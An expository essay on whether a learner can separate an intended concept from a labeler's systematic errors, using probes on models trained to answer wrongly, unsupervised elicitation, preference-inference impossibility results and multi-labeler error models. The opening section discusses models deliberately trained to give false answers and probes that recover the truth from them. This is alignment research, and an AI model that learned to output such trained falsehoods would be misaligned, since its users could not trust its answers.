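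The model needs the correct sum to work out what Bob would accept, so it's not surprising that the sum is in the model when Bob answers. For sentence pairs, though, the model can produce the mistake by spotting the word "not", without understanding the sentences. In the harder test, the best method still recovered 86% of the gap for sentence pairs, compared with 81% for addition. The models therefore kept a representation of the truth even when they didn't need it to produce the mistake.

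For questions with Alice's name, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so the training data don't determine which of the two a probe tracks, just as correct labels didn't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Probes that read middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but those that read later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues had seen that later layers were less reliable, so they chose which layer to read with a rule that favors early ones.

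They also tested two kinds of probe that use no labels and look for a direction in the model's internal state that separates statements from their negations. These rarely followed Bob but were less accurate overall. Fitting them on all the questions instead of only Alice's easy ones reduced the share of the gap recovered from 54% for both kinds to 15% for one and 36% for the other.

The design makes the truth easier to find than it might be in practice. Half of each model's training taught it to give correct answers, and a name in the question always showed which half applied. Version B has no counterpart to Alice. A network trained only on that version's labels might still distinguish raccoons from cats, but nothing in its training would connect that distinction with the word "cat" at dusk.

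### Labels without a labeler

If a model already contains the concept, it might be better to do without the labeler. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a set of examples so that each label was easy to predict from the others. For a set of labeled examples, their score is

α × Σ log *P*(label *i* | example *i*, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

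*P* is the probability the model assigns to a label given the other examples, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The second part counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labeled correct. Without it, the best-scoring labels might all be the same, just as the shortest rule for a collection of only cats was that everything is a cat. The search starts with eight randomly labeled examples, then adds or revises one label at a time, usually keeping the change only if the score rises.

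This is closely related to minimum description length, since a more probable label takes fewer bits to encode. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that when the pretrained model defines the code, maximizing the joint probability of its answers is the same as minimizing their description length. The score used by Wen and colleagues is only similar to a description length, because it predicts each label from all the others, while each label in a message can be predicted only from the ones already sent.

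They trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from an answer key, from individual people, or from GPT-4o:

| Task | Answer key or people | GPT-4o's labels | Labels that predict one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school math problem right? (GSM8K) | 78.1% (key) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a question that invites misconceptions true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (key) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
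| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% (people) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% (key) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The blog post task comes closest here to a case where labelers are often wrong. Five people identified the man's post only 60% of the time, so their labels would have been a poor guide. The team also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as a chat assistant. It scored about the same on average as one trained with high-quality human labels, but was better at chat and safety and worse at math and coding. Anthropic had reported a clearer win in a post about an earlier version of the research, where a preference model favored an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku over its human-supervised counterpart.

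In another test, Wen and colleagues replaced their labels with randomly corrupted ones of the same accuracy, and the model did much worse. Random errors did the least harm in weak-to-strong training, but the setup here was different. The patterned errors came from the same model that learned from them, so they probably matched what it would have answered anyway, and it learned little from them. The model also saw these labels as examples in its prompt, and there were too few for random errors to average out as they did over 13,000 labels.

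The method can't find a concept that isn't already prominent in the model. To show this, the team defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. As they expected, Llama's choices were no better than guessing, because nothing in the unlabeled poems indicated this preference. A few labels from a person who sometimes makes mistakes would have been more useful than the model's own labels, however well those agreed with each other.

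### Follow-ups and a failed replication

Later work found that the tasks were easier than they had seemed. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave Llama a few examples with random labels. This closed between 53% and 93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labeled ones. When the task was to choose the better reply, one randomly labeled example worked nearly as well as several correctly labeled ones. In such cases the examples mainly show the model which task to do, so it hardly matters whether their labels are right.

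A simple method that repeatedly fed the model's predictions back as examples, and removed contradictions among them, recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. But when the team increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, while the simple methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to nearly chance accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues think that large training sets add new knowledge to the model as well as bringing out what it has already learned. They did not test the original search at that size.

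They also could not reproduce the original results. On the task of choosing the better reply, the search labeled examples with about 75% accuracy, but this fell to about 46% before it finished a batch of 256. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. The original researchers confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers had met similar problems. The drop is more serious than an ordinary loss of accuracy because someone using the method without correct labels could not tell when to stop. However, Wen and colleagues had been skeptical of their own findings, and one of them had reproduced the results with different code and a different model.

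The high score on questions that invite misconceptions also needs a correction. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the check for contradictions used the answer key to require that answers with the same true label receive the same predicted label. This revealed which answers shared a label, though not whether that label was true or false. If the model recognized one false answer, the check could therefore force it to mark others false as well.

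Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built harder tests from pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong. They gave one solution in each pair, chosen at random, a distracting feature. Depending on the version, a character in the prompt agreed with that solution, or it had extra punctuation or a different tense. They tested several methods, including the repeated use of a model's own predictions, and performance fell most for the features that were most prominent to the model.

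Another experiment used political statements that a fact-checking website had rated. The prompt asked the model for either a statement's truth or its political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning with either prompt. The labels could be perfectly consistent and easy to predict from one another but still match the wrong concept.

Some methods in the study used correct labels, but only on a much easier task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. These methods were also unreliable, and combining them with label-free methods, or combining several label-free predictors, helped only sometimes. No method was reliable when nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, or when some questions had no correct answer.

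Removing the labeler therefore doesn't remove people's mistakes, because the model learned from human writing, in which many people confidently repeat the same false belief. Labels that follow such a belief would predict one another well. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as one reason not to expect their simple methods to bring out superhuman knowledge.

### How much a network's simplicity resembles description length

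Trained networks often learn easy patterns before difficult ones, which looks like a preference for short descriptions. Burns and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of label error supports this resemblance. Mislabeling all the longest texts can be described in one short clause, and the students learned that error fastest. A small model's errors are more complicated, and the students took longer to learn them. Random errors can only be described by listing them, and the students mostly ignored them. Minimum description length adds clauses in roughly this order as labels accumulate. Stopping training early works somewhat like raising λ in Zhu and Srebro's version of the principle, since both exclude clauses with too little evidence.

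A two-part code keeps random errors on an exception list, separate from the rule. Ordinary training rewards a network for matching every label, and the network can only store exceptions in the same weights that hold the rule. If training continues long enough on a limited set of labels, the network may fit the random errors too. Ordinary training also doesn't search for the smallest network that fits the labels.

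A rule's length also depends on the code used to write it, and a pretrained network's code comes from what it learned earlier. "Mentions the sun" is short in English, and if 1,000 labels followed it, it would be the shortest rule for choosing poems. The search by Wen and colleagues could not find it, because Llama hadn't learned to connect the sun with better poems. Political leaning isn't obviously shorter to define than truth, but Canavan and colleagues found it more prominent in Llama. The illustrative figures of 100 bits for "cat" and 40 for the raccoon clause would therefore differ for every network, and pretraining could reverse their order.

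None of these experiments measured description length in bits. Researchers usually discuss how *salient* a concept is to a model instead, and Burns and colleagues list finding a good definition of salience as an open question. If the only evidence that a concept has a short description for a network is that the network learned it, then description length can explain any result after the fact but can't predict whether the next network will learn the concept or the labelers' mistakes.

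## What beyond the labels could separate the concept from the mistakes?

In version B of the cat example, the shortest message included the raccoon clause in the rule for "cat" and left no mistakes. But the same clause could describe the labeler. We could send the 100-bit rule "cat", followed by a 40-bit note that this labeler labels raccoons in poor light as cats. The receiver can reconstruct all 1,000 labels from this message, as it can from the rule "cat, or a raccoon in poor light". Counting the 10 bits that state the number of exceptions, each message takes 150 bits, plus a bit or two to mark whether the clause belongs to the concept or to the labeler.

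More labels can't separate the two descriptions, because both give the same probability to every label this person might produce. The raccoon clause replaced the exception list because the list grew with every mislabeled raccoon, but the note about the labeler stays the same length. If our code happens to make one of the two descriptions 2 bits shorter, the odds in its favor are 4 to 1, and they will still be 4 to 1 after a million labels.

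*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about inferring what people want from what they do, compares this situation with a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations predict. Both theories make the same predictions, so no observation could favor either one, and physicists needn't care which is true. The choice matters more with preferences, because a machine that acts on a person's preferences would do different things under two descriptions that predict the same behavior from that person. It also matters with concepts, because the two descriptions disagree about how to classify the next raccoon at dusk.

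A comment on the post shows that the same behavior can fit opposite desires. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may want coffee, or may want to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. Someone who avoids heroin may not want it, or may want it and be making a mistake by never trying it, since they would behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it. Similarly, the labeler in version B might mean "cat or raccoon" and be wrong about every raccoon seen in *good* light. That description also fits every label and takes about as many bits as the others.

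### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person's behavior as a *policy*, which gives the person's action in every possible situation. They split the policy into two parts. The *reward function* represents what the person wants by assigning a value to each action in each situation. The *planner* is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if applying the planner to the reward function yields that policy.

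Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. To prove it, they choose the planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. So even complete knowledge of someone's behavior can't rule out any account of what they want. This could have severe consequences for a machine that tries to serve the person. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted reward signals to show that whatever the machine does, under some reward function its shortfall from the best possible behavior is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

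Theorems of this type are called *no-free-lunch* theorems, and the usual way around them is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure each pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They look at three *degenerate* pairs, which nobody would accept as accounts of a person:

- The planner is perfectly rational, and the reward function is tailored to the behavior. It gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
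- The planner ignores the reward function, which is zero everywhere.
- The planner is perfectly irrational and always picks the worst action, while the reward function is the tailored one with its sign reversed.

The argument is that simplicity doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. Any compatible pair contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. A few short instructions can then build each degenerate pair from the policy, so each one is longer than the shortest compatible pair by at most a small constant. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little length. A sensible account of a person therefore has an alternative of about the same length, in which the person wants exactly the opposite and always fails to get it.

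This depends on a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which those few instructions are short. The result is false in some languages. For example, we could design a language that abbreviates the right pair to a single symbol, but we would need to know the right pair first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account we would endorse is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, though their support for this is mostly qualitative. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human irrationality would have to include the size of each such effect. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational, and people's judgments about that differ between cultures and even within one person. The impossibility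 result doesn't depend on the conjecture, because simplicity couldn't pick out the account we would endorse even if it were exactly as short as the degenerate ones.

### The same pairs for labels

A labeler's policy is the label they would give in each case. The reward function corresponds to the intended concept, and the planner corresponds to an error model, which describes how the labels depart from that concept.

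| Planner and reward | What it says about the labeler in version B | Wrong labels among the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational planner, tailored reward | Means "cat, or raccoon in poor light" and never errs | 0 |
| Planner that ignores the reward | Says "cat" by habit, guided by no concept | None possible |
| Irrational planner, reversed reward | Means the opposite and always gives the wrong label | 1,000 |
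| The sensible pair | Means "cat" and errs on raccoons in poor light | 30 |

The first row is the simple dispositional theory of meaning, and the second is close to the view of Kripke's skeptic, who holds that there is no fact about what the labeler means. With our illustrative code lengths, the four descriptions differ by at most a few bits.

The analogy is imperfect. Planning to win a game takes many steps, so what a player does can differ from what the player wants in many ways. A label is a single choice, so the error model has much less to explain. The conjecture that the sensible account is much longer therefore hardly applies to our labeler, whose one weakness takes 40 bits to describe. The stakes also differ, because a reversed reward function could lead a machine to do the worst possible thing everywhere, while a mistaken raccoon clause causes harm only at dusk.

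The theorem covers more behavior than our example. A policy includes everything a person would do, so it includes what the labeler would say about the raccoon on a second look, and the counting that made Johnson's 115 a mistake. Holists appeal to evidence like this when they say that the best interpretation of a speaker's whole usage fixes the meaning. The theorem doesn't refute them, because they add a rule about which interpretations are best, but it does show that the rule must come from something other than the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call such rules *normative assumptions*. They note that people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

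### Could a better measure of simplicity help?

Armstrong and Mindermann considered several ways to fix the measure. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs, at least if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be about equally long would exclude all three pairs, but a pair could then use the tailored reward in some situations and the indifferent planner in the others, with the length divided between its two parts however we liked.

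We could instead use simplicity to measure how strongly behavior aims at a goal. We would take the length of the shortest program that pursues the goal as well as the person does, in a similar amount of time, and subtract the length of the goal. The rules of Go are short, but any program that plays as well and as fast as a professional is probably much longer, so a professional would score highly for the goal of winning at Go. The degenerate pairs get low scores. A program has to copy the person's every move to do as well by the tailored reward, which makes it as long as the reward. Any program does as well as the person when the reward is zero, and at least as well when the person does as badly as possible by the reversed reward.

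This is an improvement for goals, and it works by assuming that people tend to succeed at what they try to do. It doesn't help with our labels, because applying a category takes no strategy beyond the category itself. If the standard is "cat", the shortest program that labels animals as accurately as this person does is about as long as the rule "cat". If the standard is "cat, or a raccoon in poor light", the shortest such program is about as long as that rule. Both concepts therefore score roughly zero.

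Evidence from inside the person might also separate the concept from the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that almost certainly wins. She calls his bet. She may want the money, or she may have concluded from Bob's confident play that his hand is better and want to seduce him by letting him win. In the first case, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good. In the second, she estimates them from Bob's behavior and calls if they are bad. If we could read which procedure she used, we could tell what she wanted, provided we knew that the part we took for an estimate of her chances really was one. That is the problem of meaning again, for symbols in a brain. For our labeler, we would look for what they expect to see when they walk closer to the animal. If we could recognize an expectation of a cat's face, it would count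 against the bent concept.

### Several labelers

We can also ask more people. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Their subject was errors in patient records, but researchers now often apply the model to labels. Each labeler *w* has a table of probabilities *e*_w(*k*, *c*), the chance that *w* gives the label *k* when the true class is *c*. If *p(c)* is the frequency of class *c*, then for any one case

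*P*(*c* | all the labels) is proportional to *p(c)* × *e*₁(label 1, *c*) × *e*₂(label 2, *c*) × …

The method uses the current tables to calculate how probable each class is for each case, then uses these probabilities to re-estimate the tables, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose half of the animals are cats, two labelers are right 70% of the time and a third is right 99% of the time. If the first two say "cat" and the third says "not cat", the probability that the animal isn't a cat is about 95%.

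These accuracies can be calculated without an answer key from how often the labelers agree. Suppose three labelers are right 95%, 90% and 80% of the time, each is as accurate on cats as on other animals, and their errors are independent. The first and second then agree on 86% of the animals, the first and third on 77%, and the second and third on 74%. Let *b* be twice a labeler's accuracy minus 1. For any two labelers, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their *b*s. The three products are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, so the first labeler's *b* squared is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. That makes *b* equal to 0.9 and the accuracy 95%.

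But *b* could also be −0.9. Labelers who are right 5%, 10% and 20% of the time would agree just as often. This is the reversed pair from the table of planners and rewards, in which everybody means the opposite and is nearly always wrong. We exclude it by assuming that labelers are usually right. This is a very modest normative assumption, but we can't derive it from the agreement rates.

The multiplication in the formula is valid only if labelers' errors are independent once the true class is fixed. Poor light breaks this assumption because it can lead many labelers to the same mistake. If ten labelers all mistake raccoons for cats at dusk, the model treats all ten as perfect and the raccoons as cats. Adding a zoologist changes little, because the model counts the zoologist's disagreements with the other ten on 30 animals as errors and estimates the zoologist's accuracy at 97%.

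If six of the ten labelers have poor night vision and four see well, the model treats 30 labels from each of the four as errors, because that makes 120 errors instead of 180. If the numbers were reversed, it would get the raccoons right. In both cases the disagreement shows someone which 30 pictures to check, but the model fits whichever labels the majority gave.

If the model allows shared errors, perfect agreement among ten people fits ten faultless labelers and ten labelers with the same fault equally well, so agreement again can't separate the concept from the mistakes. Shared errors are a realistic possibility, because the three workers who relabeled the CIFAR-10 photographs made the same mistakes too often for their errors to be independent.

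Labelers who reach their verdicts in different ways can help separate the concept from the mistakes. Someone who identifies animals from tracks in the mud will make plenty of errors, but not because a photograph was taken in poor light. The labels alone can't show whether errors are independent in this way, because that depends on how each labeler observed the animals. Several labelers can identify real mistakes if their errors are independent; otherwise, they identify only the ways in which each person departs from the group.

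### Corrections on a closer look

A single labeler can also supply a second opinion. Suppose someone switches on a lamp and the labeler says, "That isn't a cat, and it wasn't one a minute ago." Someone who meant "cat, or raccoon in poor light" should instead say that the animal was a cat until the lamp came on. To keep the concept that includes raccoons, we would have to add that the labeler wrongly withdraws correct labels. If that takes 30 bits, the description on which the labeler means "cat" is now 30 bits shorter than the alternative, which amounts to odds of about a billion to one in its favor.

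Collecting more withdrawals doesn't increase the advantage, because one added clause covers them all. The advantage also applies only against this rival. The data still fit equally well with a description in which the labeler is indifferent and withdrawing labels is one more habit. To exclude that description, we have to assume that people mean something by their words and that withdrawing a label is evidence against that label.

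Holism about meaning makes such assumptions. In *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, Jackman (2003) weights a speaker's commitments, which include the sentences the speaker would accept if asked, by how *entrenched* they are. One commitment is more entrenched than another if the speaker would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of them is or may be false. His example is close to our raccoons. A person walking down the street often takes the water dripping from air conditioners for rain. Counting the drips as rain would make a few more of this person's remarks true, but the remarks are mistakes because it would also make more entrenched commitments false, such as "Rain doesn't come from air conditioners" and what the person would say on looking up.

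Jackman notes that someone might give up commitment A to keep B, B to keep C, and C to keep A, leaving no definite answer about which commitment weighs most. He doesn't regard this as a defect if what the person means is equally indefinite. Another difficulty is that which beliefs survive revision may depend on who does the arguing and in what order. In an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

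Corrections from other people need the same care. In *Foundationalism, Coherentism and Rule-Following Scepticism*, Jackman gives them only provisional weight. We usually assume that we mean what our neighbors mean and accept their corrections, but sometimes we conclude that we use the word differently. Even an accepted correction may not mark a mistake. Someone who says they have arthritis in the thigh may stop saying so after talking to a doctor. According to *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge*, they might do this only to match everyone else's usage, without thinking that what they said was false. Paid labelers have an obvious reason to do the same. If a supervisor tells them to count foxes as cats, they will, and we can't infer from this what they meant by "cat" before.

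The question for the labeler is therefore whether the earlier label was wrong, and the answer is itself a label, on a new kind of case. Like the review of the sentence labels, it can't catch a mistake that the labeler still believes, and we have to decide beforehand that the second answer overrides the first. Christiano's step of having careful labelers correct quick ones relies on a similar decision. Jackman concedes something close to this in his account of meaning. A speaker's usage and dispositions are natural facts, but the standard of coherence we use to get from those facts to a meaning may not be.

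### Judgments about which judgments to trust

A labeler can also give general feedback, such as that labels given in poor light are unreliable. This applies to foxes and hares as well as raccoons, and nobody has to look at any of them again. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski (2020) argues that learning systems should use feedback like this. His main example is language. Most of what we know about correct usage comes from how people speak, but a child has to learn the language without learning all the slips. A program trained to imitate text learns both. No source is fully reliable, because speakers make mistakes, the grammar rules they can state have exceptions, and their judgments about what sounds right are sometimes wrong. Demski therefore wants a system that can learn when *any* piece of feedback is wrong, including feedback about other feedback.

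It would help to treat labels as evidence with a stated strength, which a system can later overrule. Suppose that in version B we treat labels given in poor light as 70% reliable. Each dusk raccoon marked "cat" then favors the raccoon clause by log₂(0.7/0.3), or about 1.2 bits. Thirty of them favor it by 37 bits, less than the 40 bits the clause takes, so the simplest rule is now "cat". But at the same rate of error, 1,100 labels include 33 dusk raccoons, which favor the clause by just over 40 bits, and the clause enters the rule. Assuming a lower reliability delays this, but at any value above 50%, the clause still enters once there are enough labels.

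If we ignore the poor-light labels altogether, the shortest rule for the remaining labels is "cat", however many we collect, because the clause has nothing left to explain. That rule also correctly classifies raccoons at dusk. So simplicity can pick out the concept, as the original proposal intended, if we know from some other source which labels to leave out.

Demski recognizes that weakening feedback isn't enough, so he also asks for *reinterpretable* feedback. A system might learn that a person's judgments are worse just before lunch, or that when they call something "weird" they sometimes mean that it is bad. It would need an error model, a theory of how feedback relates to what people mean, and it would have to learn that model from further feedback. As he points out, this leads to a regress. We can't write down what we value, so we have a machine learn it. Then we have to specify how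 it should learn, and if we have it learn that too, we face the same problem one level up. He thinks each step gains something. He hopes for a single learner that covers all the levels at once, with a preference for simplicity as a good starting rule that needs other information added to it.

People could also give feedback on how a system reached an answer. This would break the tie in version B, because we could reject the description that makes being a cat depend on the light, even though it predicts every label. Demski points out that a standard Bayesian learner handles such feedback badly. If we rule out "cat, or raccoon in poor light", the learner spreads that hypothesis's probability over the remaining ones, including "cat, or raccoon at dusk", which becomes slightly more probable. The learner needs to infer what was wrong with the rejected hypothesis, and it could infer this incorrectly.

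He sketched a system meant to accept feedback at every level, and concluded that it failed mainly on reinterpretation, because the way it turned feedback into changes was fixed in advance. People may also be worse at judging which labels to trust than at labeling animals. A labeler who wrongly believes they see well at dusk will report that their dusk labels are reliable, and that general statement will then make 30 mistakes look correct instead of exposing them. General judgments do reduce the number of things we have to get right, from one for each word to perhaps one for each kind of viewing condition, but we still have to get those right.

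### Writing down how the labeler errs

If we know how a labeler errs, we can infer the concept from the labels. The most common error model in research on preferences assumes that people usually choose the better option and make random errors. Applied to version B, it favors the raccoon clause, as the exception list did. With an error rate of 3%, each dusk raccoon marked "cat" adds log₂(0.97/0.03), or about 5 bits, in favor of the clause. After 30 raccoons, the odds in its favor are about 10³³ to 1, even after subtracting the clause's 40 bits. The model gives this false conclusion almost total certainty because it cannot represent a labeler who makes the same mistake repeatedly. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of what people want can likewise lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

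We might therefore learn the error model instead of assuming one. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such method a promising first try. It starts with a planner that errs only at random, then adjusts that planner to fit a person whose errors are systematic. Starting there rules out a labeler who is always wrong, but in version B it favors the wrong description. A model of a labeler who means "cat, or raccoon in poor light" and never errs already fits every label, so the method would leave it unchanged.

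The opposite bias is to keep the concept simple and put complications into the error model. Suppose we count each bit of the concept twice and each bit of the error model once. "Cat" with a note about raccoons then scores 240, and the concept with the raccoon clause scores 280, so we get the right answer. But the rule based partly on fur needs a 40-bit clause for hairless cats. If we leave that clause out of the concept and note instead that the labeler calls certain hairless animals cats, the score is again 240 rather than 280, and we wrongly conclude that the labeler is mistaken about hairless cats. Because the two clauses are equally long, no relative weight on the concept and the error model will put the hairless-cat clause in the concept and the raccoon clause in the error model.

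One clause is about the animal and the other is about the light, so we could adopt the rule that a clause about the thing itself belongs to the concept and a clause about viewing conditions belongs to the error model. This rule is short, sensible for names of animals, and gives the right answer in both cases. It would be wrong for words like "silhouette" and "glare", which are about viewing conditions. It also can't help with the mislabeled ferrets in ImageNet, or with a speaker who calls beeches elms, because the clauses that describe those mistakes mention only the animals and the trees.

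The remaining option is to learn the error model from cases that an expert has also labeled. A zoologist could identify 100 animals that the labeler has already labeled, including a few raccoons in poor light. Comparing the two sets of labels could show what mistakes the labeler makes in poor light. If the labeler makes the same sort of error with every word, we could then correct their labels for foxes, hares and badgers that no zoologist has checked, so a small number of expert labels would improve many others. The correction is only as good as the zoologist's labels, which can also be wrong.
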